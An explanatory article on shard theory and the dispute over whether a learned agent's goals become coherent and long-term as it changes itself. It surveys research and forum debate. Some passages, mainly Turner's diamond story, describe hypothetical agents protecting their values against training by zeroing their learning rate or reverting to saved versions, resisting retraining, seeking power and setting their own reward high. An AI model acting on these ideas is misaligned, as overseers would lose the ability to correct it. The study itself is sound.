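# Whether a learned agent's goals become coherent and long-term as the agent changes itself

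## Learned heuristics, long-term goals and the ways an agent can change itself

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions in ways it acquired through training rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Examples include chess programs that improved by playing themselves and language models that write code and browse the web. Training usually gives such an agent many separate habits, each suited to a certain kind of situation. Some agents also learn to plan ahead, and a growing number can influence what they learn next or rewrite parts of themselves.

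Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about what happens to an agent's learned habits as it changes itself. A few long-term goals, or even just one, may come to determine its behavior. The agent may instead remain a mixture of habits permanently, or its next batch of experience may shape it more than any habit or goal it has now. The answer matters for safety because people can probably retrain an agent guided by many habits more easily than one that pursues a single goal over years and resists changes to that goal.

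### What a reward does to an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that came before a high reward become more likely in similar situations. If the agent is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into actions.

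The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner illustrate this with a baby and a pouch of juice. In the version in *Shard theory*, an essay that checks their ideas against psychology and neuroscience, a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab at the pouch, and later to move around to find it. Sugar on the tongue triggers a reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the part of learning that identifies which thoughts and movements led to the reward, then strengthens the reaching.

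REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, fits on one line:

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, R for the reward, and π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. Suppose the baby sees a pouch and can reach for it or ignore it. Both options start with a score of 0, so each is 50% likely. The baby reaches and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the score for reaching rises by 0.5 and the score for ignoring falls by 0.5, so the chance of reaching next time is about 73%.

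In that line, R only scales the size of the update. Nothing there gives the agent a desire for reward, or even a concept of it. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* illustrates this by replacing the reward rule with one that always returns zero. Under some algorithms, such as REINFORCE, where the whole right-hand side becomes zero, learning stops and the agent keeps behaving as before without ever receiving a reward again.

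In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training will not, in general, produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. His example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a reward button. The robot's active thoughts at that moment are about trash, so the button strengthens those thoughts. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to seize it, because no past reward strengthened button-seeking. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer cares about trash.

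Some textbook theorems guarantee that an agent will learn the best possible policy for its reward. Value iteration, for example, is a method with such a guarantee. It keeps a table with a value for every situation and passes the value of each rewarding situation back to the ones that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back step by step until the agent set out to get it. Turner replies that such guarantees require far more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive.

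Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that mostly want other things. So we can't infer that an agent wants reward from the fact that it was selected for getting reward. This doesn't show that reward-seeking is rare, and Turner himself allows that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen it, because reward is then what the tasks have in common. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* adds a scenario in which a curious and very capable agent, given a large bonus for exploring, tries setting its own reward to a high value. The scenario requires eight conditions to hold at once, though none of them seems absurd.

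A bigger gap is that the argument addresses agents that learn by methods like the one above. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed language models that first learn from text, which are now the usual case. A model that has read about reinforcement learning already has the concept of reward when its own reinforcement begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The argument still supports the more modest claim that a reward rule does not by itself determine what the agent will want, which is enough for the dispute about goals.

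### Heuristics, shards and plans

The baby's first lesson is a heuristic, a learned tendency towards certain actions when the agent recognises a certain kind of situation. In this case, the baby reaches when it sees the pouch. Pope and Turner's shard theory uses a broader term, "shard", for any influence on decisions that past reinforcement formed and that is active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives a social example. A friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens whatever led to it, such as telling a joke or deciding to meet. In time, the person has something like a friendship shard.

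Several shards can be active at once, which the theory compares to bidding. On one reading, each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network converts the totals into probabilities. If the sight of juice adds 3 to "reach" and an adult's smile adds 1 to "turn to the adult", the baby reaches about 88% of the time. If the pouch is hidden, the juice shard adds nothing and the figure drops to about 27%. Whether real networks work this way is unknown. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* leaves the question to research on the insides of networks. It also argues that, for plain reinforcement learning, the term "shard" is too broad to yield many testable predictions. The paper *Shard theory* criticises the theory's account of humans for neglecting top-down influences in the brain, which may make value-learning less local than the juice example implies.

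Some shards involve planning, unlike simple reflexes. An older child may remind a parent on Monday to buy juice on Saturday, and may refuse a trip to the park that would clash with the shopping. That child has a long-horizon component (shard theorists say "agentic shard"), a part that plans ahead to pursue an outcome across many situations. It affects what the child does even when no juice is present.

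It is less clear how reinforcement would build such a planner than how it builds reflexes. We can easily picture an agent learning actions backwards from each rewarded outcome, each action being the thing to do at that point. It is much harder to say how credit assignment would improve an inner search through possible plans, or select the few outcomes the search aims at. According to a reply to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, there is still a reason to expect planners, because a shard steers best towards what once reinforced it if it is sensitive to how the agent's choices bring that thing about.

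The agent at the far end has a utility function, which assigns a number U(o) to every possible outcome o. It always takes the action a with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Much confusion comes from treating a utility function, which ranks outcomes, as the same thing as a reward, which is an event in training that changes the agent.

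Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of preferences and do not defeat one another. A baby that lets go of a pouch to grab an adult's hand, then lets go of the hand to grab the pouch, and ends up with neither, is not very coherent. Neither is someone who would pay a little each time to trade water for milk, milk for juice and juice for water, which philosophers call a money pump.

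### Three routes by which an agent can change itself

For the question of goals, self-modification has to cover any way an agent's own choices change how it later decides, not just the usual example of a program editing its own source code. There are three such ways, and all exist in the systems of 2026, though at very different levels of maturity.

An agent can choose the experience it learns from. *Two notions of a goal* observes that an agent whose training has ended acts without learning, whereas a continual learner, such as a person, does both at once. Every action a continual learner takes therefore also affects the learner itself. Someone who fears becoming too fond of sweets can stay out of the sweet shop. In shard terms, an agent can try to have the shards it approves of active just before and during a reward, so that the reward strengthens those shards. The trash robot that leaves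 its button alone is also choosing what it learns from. Its choice is an example of goal preservation, the tendency of a planner to protect its present goals because changing them would lead to less of what it now wants.

Some systems already generate their own training tasks or data, and people designed them to become more skilled. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which turns an agent's failures on the web into new training tasks, and Tool-R0, in which a task generator and a task solver improve together. Another system, SEAL, writes its own training data and then trains on it.

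An agent can also write its own memory and tools, which changes what it has to work with next time but leaves its weights unchanged. Voyager saves skills as small programs that it can run again, and A-MEM revises old memories as new experience arrives. Under the definition in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, storage counts as self-modification only if the stored record affects later behaviour. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) studies agents of this type, which keep their weights frozen and store everything they learn in the harness, meaning the prompts, code and stored notes around the model. A change in its notes alone could lead such an agent to pursue something new.

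The most direct way for an agent to change itself is to edit its code, its weights or a successor. Editing code is well established in research. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change itself only if it could prove the change was beneficial. *MemCodex* (2026) describes how later systems dropped the proof and kept whichever variants did well in tests; the best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps an archive of its versions. These tests measure skill, so a change in the agent's goals could go unnoticed. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI up to 21 November 2026, reports that a system called ELITE went from 60.0% to 85.6% on a software engineering test by changing its harness, without changing the underlying model.

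Experiments in which models edit their own weights are at an early stage. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, with training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

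AI systems help to build their successors, but under human direction. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called that figure uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

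### Displacement, coherence and retention

The claim that an agent's goals "become coherent and long-term" combines three claims, and one can be true without the others. The first, displacement, is that long-horizon components gain control of what the agent does. The second, coherence, is that the agent's behaviour comes to fit one consistent set of goals. The third, retention, is that the agent's current values survive later learning and self-modification. When they do not survive, this is usually called value drift.

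Displacement alone, in which long-term planners replace reflexes, can leave an agent with goals that conflict and later change. For example, by age ten, the baby who learned to seek juice might have two planners in place of her old reflexes, one aimed at getting sweet drinks and the other at winning adults' approval. She starts saving for a soda machine on Monday, spends the savings on a present for her teacher on Tuesday, and asks for the present back on Wednesday. Both planners have long-term goals, but they keep disrupting each other's plans. A few years later, after she changes schools, both have turned into an interest in music.

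An agent can behave coherently without planning. If an infant's only habits are to take juice when there is juice, and milk when there is only milk, then everything it does fits a preference for juice over milk. A month in which only milk brings a reward could reverse that preference.

When the rewards stop, learning stops too, and the agent only retains the values it already has. The baby that keeps dropping the pouch for the hand and the hand for the pouch will then do so indefinitely, because its values are stable but incoherent.

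Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a language model resists retraining, that is evidence for retention, but the model could still be protecting a jumble of habits.

### The dispute since 2022

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk pictured an advanced AI as the maximizer of a single utility function, and looked for a function that would be safe to maximize without limit. The current dispute began in July 2022, when Pope, Turner and colleagues started *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that proposed a different picture. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the alignment podcast AXRP (2023), described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

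Nobody has settled the matter since. In a March 2026 forum exchange, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant said that shards describe current language models fairly well, and that greater intelligence and reflection (reasoning about one's own values and decisions) would by default turn later models into maximizers. Another wondered whether shard theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage, before the more agentic shards take over.

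Four views have come out of this. The first is that long-horizon components displace heuristics, because a part of the agent that plans ahead can steer it away from the situations in which the other parts act and gain strength. The second is that reflection matters most. Through reflection, an agent's competing values either reach a compromise and act together (Turner calls this a values handshake) or come to look like special cases of something simpler (Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, calls this value systematization). The third is that a learned agent can remain a mixture indefinitely, since the arguments that inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage do not show that training or reflection must remove it. The fourth is that the data and environment the agent meets next will shape its later values more than its present internal structure does.

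## The view that long-horizon components displace heuristics

The argument that long-horizon components displace heuristics depends mostly on a difference in timing. A heuristic activates only once the situation that triggers it has arisen, but a component that plans can act earlier and so have some influence over which situations arise.

### How a planner could starve a heuristic

For example, a student might play video games whenever she sees her console, but also plan ahead to finish her degree. She foresees that she will play games if she spends the evening at home, so she goes to the library. Nothing there triggers the gaming habit, so a good evening's work reinforces her planning and leaves the habit unchanged. Next time, her planning influences her choice slightly more, and she is more likely to go to the library again.

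The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, who broke shard theory into separate claims and questioned each one, gives this as the reason agentic shards would come to control an agent. The habit can't keep her out of the library in return, because it would have to be active while she decides where to go, when no console is in sight. Chan adds that regularization, which is any training technique that pushes a network towards simplicity, probably speeds up the process. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so the weights behind an idle habit fade while those that reinforcement keeps renewing hold their size.

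He also sketches a toy model. Each component produces one number, its logit, and the agent follows a component's advice with a probability that depends on how its logit compares with the others, by a rule known as the softmax. For a heuristic with logit h and a planner with logit p:

heuristic's share of decisions = e^h / (e^h + e^p)

Chan gives no figures for the model, so the ones here are only illustrative. If the heuristic's logit stays at 2 while the planner's starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each update, the heuristic determines 88% of decisions at the start, 50% after 20 updates, and 2% after 60.

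If the heuristic also gains 0.1 per update, the difference between the two logits stays at 2. The softmax depends only on that difference, so the heuristic keeps its 88% however long training goes on. If the heuristic gains half as fast as the planner, its share falls, but slowly.

| Updates | Heuristic gains nothing | Heuristic gains 0.05 per update | Heuristic gains 0.1 per update |
|---|---|---|---|
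| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 20 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 40 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 60 | 2% | 27% | 88% |

So the result depends on the planner being reinforced more than the heuristic, which isn't guaranteed for a new planner. A heuristic that makes 88% of the decisions is also active before 88% of the rewards, if its decisions are any good. To be reinforced more, the planner has to keep the agent out of situations that activate the heuristic. Some of these are hard to avoid, since even a student who stays away from a console still gets hungry and tired.

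The model also uses a single logit for the planner in all situations. In a real network, evenings in the library might raise the planner's influence there but do very little to raise it at home, in front of the console. The gaming habit would then be as strong as ever at home, the only place it acts, and would show itself the first time the library was closed. Weight decay could still weaken the habit, but only if the habit's weights do nothing else useful, and much of what goes into playing a game (reading a screen, predicting what comes next) has other uses.

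Chan expects agents to become more agentic overall as they become more coherent, but he doesn't know whether some components will take control from others or whether components will merge and reconcile, which would be closer to Turner's values handshake. He also points out that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. This makes displacement hard to check, because a researcher would have to identify the same heuristic before and after the change.

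A planner may also not be separate from the heuristics it is supposed to displace. Some defenders of shard theory think that an agent plans by running its heuristics repeatedly, feeding their output back in as input, much as a language model writes a plan one word at a time with the same circuits it uses for everything else. One heuristic brings a possible action to mind, another brings up what usually follows, and a third makes the result feel attractive or unpleasant. If that is right, a planner that got rid of the heuristics would be removing its own parts. It could still starve particular habits, like the one with the console, but "planners displace heuristics" would wrongly describe what an agent turns into.

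### Heuristics absorbed into broader values

Simpler and broader values can also absorb heuristics, which then lose their independence without being outcompeted. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, compares this process to progress in science. Physicists kept Newton's mechanics when they accepted general relativity, but they now treat it as a special case.

An AI that learned in training to be curious, gain access to more tools and stockpile resources might come to treat all of these as instances of gaining power over the world. Another AI, whose values include obedience and ordinary human morality, might adopt the goal of doing what a person would have wanted in some idealized setting. Ngo would welcome the second result, but he worries that nobody can easily predict or detect which way the process will go.

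Ngo sees two pressures, one of which is towards simplicity. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, tends to find simple solutions, and weight decay strengthens this tendency. Researchers have seen networks suddenly get much better at new examples long after their error on the training examples stopped falling, a phenomenon called grokking. The usual explanation is that training had moved the network to a simpler solution that generalizes. Ngo's shortest summary of his idea is "grokking values".

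The other pressure, which he calls conservatism, favours keeping existing values and goals. Gradient descent moves weights in small steps, and it may have more trouble changing a network's early layers than its later ones. Developers also have a reason to build in conservatism, because a model whose core motives often shifted would be unreliable.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has ten separate values, each adding 1 unit of complexity. A single broad value would add only 3 units but would change 5 of the agent's 100 familiar choices. If each changed choice counts as 1 unit, the total is 10 for the ten values and 8 for the broad value, so the agent adopts the broad value. If each changed choice counts as 2 units, the broad value's total rises to 13 and the agent keeps its ten values. Nobody knows how a real network would weigh changed choices against complexity, or has a good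 measure of either. Ngo notes that the distance the weights move is not very informative, because systematization might keep most goals in place and change only which ones the agent wants for their own sake.

That change can matter a great deal. Suppose someone values honesty for itself and then becomes a utilitarian, a person who cares above all about total welfare. She concludes that honesty is good only because it is usually useful, so she starts to lie when lying is more useful. Her habit of telling the truth may still govern nearly everything she says, and an observer would notice no change until she told her first useful lie. Ngo thinks discussions of shards miss this possibility, so he doubts arguments that shards make AI risk very unlikely.

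Training can also replace a broad value with a narrower one. If an AI that values resources in general is trained further in an environment where money is the only resource, "get money" earns as much reward as "get resources". If "get money" is also simpler to represent, it may be the only value that remains. Ngo calls this value concretization and suggests that it might even counteract deception, because a hidden goal that almost never affects what the AI does is extra complexity that training could remove. Simplicity therefore doesn't always favour long-term goals, but it does when the agent's experience is varied enough for one broad value to replace many narrow ones.

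A reader raised the most basic objection in the discussion below the essay, asking why an agent has to resolve conflicts between its values at all. It could act on whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. Ngo argues that an agent with clashing rules often has no well-defined answer about what to do, and that the rules themselves are vague. For example, it may be unclear whether a misleading silence counts as a lie. He expects a highly capable mind to be able to notice and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

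The rule "follow the stronger feeling" always produces an action, so an agent that uses it never gets stuck. The action may depend on mood or wording, but that is a reason to change only if the agent minds the variation or loses something by it. A curious philosopher might mind, but most people are content to like different foods on different days, and Ngo himself observes that they rarely feel an urge to systematize their tastes.

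Another critic in the *Value systematization* discussion argues that an agent that values X, Y and Z for themselves has no reason to start caring about W, a neat rule that generates all three. The agent would use W as a shortcut for quick decisions and occasionally check that W still served X, Y and Z. The critic thinks people drift from particular attachments to grand principles because they forget which was the means and which the end.

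Ngo replied that a better concept changes the older concepts it builds on. Before Darwin, people had a notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with theology. Afterwards they saw that the old notion had never been clear enough to keep. In the same way, an agent may find that X was never quite well defined. The critic accepted that this happens but thought it minor, because it requires a preference for simplicity strong enough to overrule the values being simplified. After all, the simplest set of values is to have none. Much of their disagreement is about how strong this preference is, and Ngo thinks it is strong in most agents.

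The evidence so far comes almost entirely from people, and it is mixed. Utilitarians are Ngo's clearest case, but another participant doubted that many self-described strict utilitarians have really changed their values. He thought they seemed more like people with a verbal part that fights and sometimes suppresses the other parts. Chess expertise seems to develop in the opposite direction, with rules becoming finer and gaining exceptions. If anything, Ngo expects AIs to systematize less than people do, because artificial networks are less constrained by space and data than brains are and so have less need to economize. He agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

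### Skill at long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a reason to expect strong long-horizon components to appear. In 2023, AI systems were poor at long projects and showed little that looked like desire. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact, and that the systems would come to want things as they got better at long tasks.

Soares uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there however its opponent plays. A long project in the real world runs into surprises, and an agent that switched to a new target after each one would never finish. So anything that finishes such projects must keep returning to some target. Soares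 adds that the target needn't be the one the trainers intended.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, thinks Soares links ability much too closely to wanting. A system can be good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X, and it could answer the same question about Y just as well. A user can change what such a system pursues by changing the question, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk concern goals that users can neither change nor test for. Christiano suspects that Soares's argument is persuasive because it switches from one of these senses of "want" to the other.

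A defender of Soares can answer that nobody can write out a plan for a large project in advance, because a project with 30 surprises, each of which could go two ways, has more than a billion possible courses. The system has to keep reasoning as events unfold, and the part that does this reasoning retains the target. The obvious response is that someone can ask the question again after each surprise.

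A person could train an AI on a six-month project by reviewing its work one hour at a time and rating how promising each hour's work looks for the project. An AI trained this way would more plausibly want to do an hour's work that gets a good rating, or something close to that, than want the project's outcome six months later. It might also do the project worse than an AI trained on final results, and how much worse is an open question.

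Christiano also expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, and in particular to want reward or something that reliably goes with it. But he thinks the pressure toward this comes from getting high reward in a wide variety of settings, and has little to do with the length of the tasks.

Soares's argument does not establish displacement, because it applies to whole systems and displacement concerns the parts inside one. A language model can work on a project for weeks because a simple program repeatedly gives it the same instructions and prompts it for the next step. The system as a whole returns to its target after every obstacle, so by Soares's definition it wants the outcome, even though the model inside may contain no component that aims at anything beyond the current step. Skill at long tasks does show that something holds the target steady, but it could be a line in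 a text file outside the model.

Even a real long-term desire may not act to preserve itself at the expense of others. In the debate over Soares's argument, one participant compared many human desires to a business that makes apple pies. The business opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, and making pies never becomes a self-preserving goal. Similarly, someone may plan her weeks around getting outdoors for as long as it does her good, and then give up the desire. A component like that could guide an agent's plans for a year without displacing its other components.

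### Shards as a middle stage

Some people on the displacement side accept most of shard theory but think it describes only an early stage of an agent's development. *In defense of wrapper minds*, a forum essay, accepts that agents go through a stage as bundles of shards but predicts that training will push them towards becoming wrapper minds, agents in which one fixed goal governs everything else. The essay allows that this process might stop partway, as it has in people.

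The later stage might begin when an agent turns its reflexes into explicit goals. For example, a woman who fears spiders accepts a bet to sleep in an abandoned house. Her fear becomes active when she sees a spider or thinks of one, but she never pictures the inside of the house, so she accepts. If she had noticed the pattern in her own behaviour and concluded "I want to avoid spiders", she could check any plan for spiders, including plans unlike anything she had done before, and she would turn the bet down. The explicit goal covers cases that she would otherwise have had to learn one by one. An agent that did this with all its reflexes might come to plan from its explicit goals and rarely use the reflexes.

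That last step is open to doubt. When the woman checks her plan and finds that there will be spiders, something still has to make her drop it. If the old fear does that, it still controls her behavior, and planning only alerts her to spiders sooner. For the goal to displace the fear, the conclusion "I want to avoid spiders" would have to make her drop the plan even if the fear were gone.

The essay's main argument, though, is that training in a sufficiently varied environment would have to produce something that generates new heuristics on the spot, because no set of heuristics small enough to fit in the agent's memory could cope with the whole environment. On this argument, the generator would also have to rank above the heuristics, so that it could suppress or rewrite the ones that stopped working when circumstances changed.

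A critic in the *In defense of wrapper minds* discussion agreed with everything up to the ranking, but asked why the heuristics couldn't invoke the generator when needed, store its output, and then carry on as before. "In an unfamiliar situation, think about how to get back to a familiar one" is itself a heuristic, and in an agent that has it, that heuristic determines when planning starts. Many people use planning this way, and can pursue almost any goal for an afternoon without committing to one for life. On this view, an agent could become very good at long-term planning while its heuristics stayed in control instead of being displaced.

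The same critic found the selection argument close to circular, because if a training run produced a capable agent without the expected goal, a defender could always say the environment hadn't been varied enough. Alex Turner has a similar complaint about selection arguments in general. Wolves with sniper rifles would do far better than wolves without them, but no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a rifle. Predicting what training will build requires knowing both what would score well and which small changes are available at each step, and nobody yet knows which changes are available for goals inside large networks.

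### When practice turns plans into habits

In animals, control can also pass from planning to habit. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test to tell the two apart. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the pellets repulsive to the rats by giving them a drug that made them ill after eating. Finally they gave the lever back, but it no longer delivered pellets. A rat that presses because it wants pellets and expects to get them should now press less, while one that presses out of habit, because the lever is there, should carry on.

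After moderate training, the rats pressed the lever less, so they had been acting with the outcome in mind. Adams then varied the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had become repulsive, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. With more practice, the rats' pressing had come to depend less on the outcome and more on the lever.

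Proponents of the displacement view have to explain this, because the conditions are ordinary. The heuristic was active before every reward, as in the right-hand column of the table, and nothing kept the animal away from the lever. In a stable environment, a habit also gives the same result as a plan with much less effort. A learned agent that does similar tasks millions of times seems to be in much the same position as the rats with 500 pellets.

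In people the effect has been surprisingly hard to find. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce habits by overtraining and had failed each time. Two of the five were attempts to repeat the one earlier human experiment that had found the effect. The failures could mean that better planners keep control of their habits, which would support the displacement view, but de Wit's team also raised the possibility that such tests are insensitive to the amount of training people get. A few laboratory sessions are far less practice than years of driving the same way to work, which can lead people to drive there by habit on a day off.

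Defenders of displacement can reply that planners both install habits and overrule them. A learner driver practises changing gear so that she can stop thinking about it. A utilitarian follows rules of thumb that she once judged useful, rather than calculating the welfare of the world before each sentence she says. A person who feels sick and finds the thought of cake revolting can still order one for next week's party, because she knows that she will want it by then.

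If this is right, the share of decisions a component makes, which the softmax model tracks, is a poor measure of its control. A planner could leave 99% of an agent's actions to habits and still control the agent, provided the habits change when they stop serving the planner's goal. The habits of the rats with 500 pellets didn't change this way, since the rats kept pressing when they had good reason to stop. An agent that can inspect and rewrite its own habits would be much better able than a rat to keep them serving its goal, but its control would come from that ability, which skill at planning ahead doesn't supply.

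## The view that reflection merges an agent's values into one coherent goal

An agent that can inspect its own habits may notice that they conflict, and it may be able to rewrite them so that they don't. Some theorists expect learned agents to become coherent mainly in this way, without any part of the agent having to defeat the others. An agent that keeps undoing its own work gets less of everything it values, so changing its habits could satisfy all of its values better.

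Turner's values handshake, unlike Ngo's value systematization, keeps the old values and changes only how the agent trades them off against each other.

### A made-up agent that values diamonds

Alex Turner (2022) describes a handshake in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, an invented story about training an AI to make diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are far simpler than human values. He wanted to know whether ordinary rewards could produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is stupid and still does once it is smart. He expected many of his details to be wrong.

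The story starts with a network that has learned to predict a lot of data about the world and to imitate people moving around in simulations. Some of those people walk up to diamonds because they want them, so the network has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. The trainers then give it a robot body and reward it for approaching a diamond. They penalize it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Since the network already has this concept, the simplest adjustment that fits these rewards is something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

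At this stage the agent knows nothing about its training and can't yet connect its thoughts over long periods. It therefore can't pretend to care about diamonds to protect some other value, so Turner concludes that the rewards change what actually motivates it.

The tasks then get harder, each ending with a diamond. Solving a maze strengthens maze-solving habits and winning at chess strengthens chess habits, but both also strengthen the diamond shard, which becomes active in most situations. The trainers also offer gambles. The agent can take two diamonds for certain and get a negative reward, or take a 50% chance of five diamonds and get a positive reward. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the reward strengthens whatever in the agent favours a larger expected number of diamonds.

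Along the way the agent acquires other values. It comes to seek power, because resources and options help with many tasks, and it likes playing and winning games. It also weakly values human approval and the reward itself.

A critic in the discussion of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that the agent's main value would be diamonds. The critic argued that people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards, so a shard that fits both the mistakes and the correct cases would earn more reward than one that fits only diamonds. The critic added that the agent might learn to dislike distant diamonds, because the trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and never for making them. A defender replied that the agent would probably end up with many shards, each with a slightly different concept of a diamond, and would prefer cut and polished stones because those are what people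 have in mind. That seems plausible, but any later compromise would then have to cover many more shards.

Another reader questioned whether the first diamond shard would keep its advantage. The story depends on training building on values that already work. In a very large network, each update changes the weights only slightly and may strengthen every value that fits the rewards instead of building on the first one. The reader wasn't sure of this, because developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore the first shard's advantage.

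### From self-prediction to a handshake

In Turner's story, reflection begins as a by-product of prediction. The network is still learning to predict its observations, which now depend on its own actions. Turner compares the network to someone who wants pretzels only when they are nearby. If she doesn't know this about herself and plans to walk past a bag of them on her way out, she will wrongly predict that she won't eat any. An agent that knows which situations activate which shards predicts better, so training favours self-knowledge. In the same way, the agent gradually learns how rewards change it.

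The agent can then protect its values. Each time seeking power succeeds, the power-seeking shard gets a little stronger, and in time it might crowd out the diamond shard. While the agent still bases its decisions mainly on diamonds, it can predict that this change would lead to fewer diamonds, and avoid it. It might test each update on an isolated copy of itself, or return to a saved version if its values have shifted. It could also block a harmful update by temporarily setting its learning rate to zero.

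Turner thinks the agent would be better at this than human engineers, because it can read its own weights and training records and its successors would run on modified versions of its own thinking. But he notes that an agent whose values have already changed might no longer want to return to the saved version.

Even with stable values, the agent has habits that clash. One part of the diamond shard favours acquiring diamonds and is active almost everywhere. Another part favours looking at diamonds and is active only when some are nearby. The agent may therefore stop to look at the diamonds in front of it and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. If it could acquire the 100 first and then come back to look at the others, doing so would be a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. The agent rewrites itself to make all such improvements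 and ends up with one utility function that is active in every situation.

In a handshake, the agent considers a plan to change how it decides, and each active shard raises or lowers the plan's score according to the outcomes the agent predicts. The agent adopts a plan that scores well with all of them, so nothing inside it has to negotiate, despite the name. This only works for shards that respond to predictions. If the looking shard is a pure reflex ("when a diamond is in view, look at it"), it won't raise or lower the score of a plan to look later.

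One reader complained that shard theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with something like competing rational agents, but explains little of what happens in between. In the reader's view, the theory hadn't solved the old puzzle of how a bundle of habits becomes an agent, but had only moved it inside the agent. Turner thought the gap was smaller than that, but agreed it was substantial.

He later added a note that his story isn't meant to produce a diamond maximizer, which he thinks would be extremely hard to produce. The final utility function can give weight to power and games as well as diamonds. So the handshake leads to one goal only in the sense of one consistent ranking of outcomes, and that ranking could reflect values nearly as varied as the ones that went into it.

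### Dogs, diamonds and the rate of exchange

In a separate exchange, Turner said that a wide range of minds made of shards would eventually turn into something like expected-utility maximizers, but he called this a "somewhat mild statement". He imagined caring about both dogs and diamonds. If thoughts of dogs distract him while he works, he does worse overall and ends up with fewer diamonds and less chance to care for dogs. Given time and enough ability to change themselves, his shards would settle on a way of making decisions that avoids this.

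Trade makes the loss easy to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has 10 dogs and 10 diamonds. At a kennel, where its dog shard is more active, it gives 3 diamonds for 1 dog. At a jeweller's, where its diamond shard is more active, it gives 2 dogs for 1 diamond. It now has 9 dogs and 8 diamonds, so it has lost 1 dog and 2 diamonds.

If the agent always valued a dog at r diamonds, it would not make both trades, because the kennel trade is a gain only if r is more than 3 and the jeweller's only if r is less than 0.5.

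| Value of a dog, in diamonds | Trade at the kennel | Trade at the jeweller's | Dogs | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the place | accepts | accepts | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | accepts | refuses | 11 | 7 |
| 1 | refuses | refuses | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | refuses | accepts | 8 | 11 |

The last three agents are all coherent, but they have different goals. Coherence requires an agent to have a fixed rate but doesn't determine what that rate is.

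A handshake narrows the choice of rate a little, because every party has to gain from it. At a rate of 5, the agent ends up with 7 diamonds, one fewer than when it was incoherent, so a diamond shard that responded to this prediction would count against the change. At a rate of 0.2, the dog shard would count against it for the same reason. Any rate between 0.5 and 3 leaves the agent with more dogs and more diamonds, as long as these are the only trades on offer. Mutual gain doesn't determine which of these rates the agent adopts, but the rate affects which other trades it accepts. If somebody offers a dog for 2 diamonds, an agent with a rate of 1 will refuse and an agent with a rate of 2.5 will accept.

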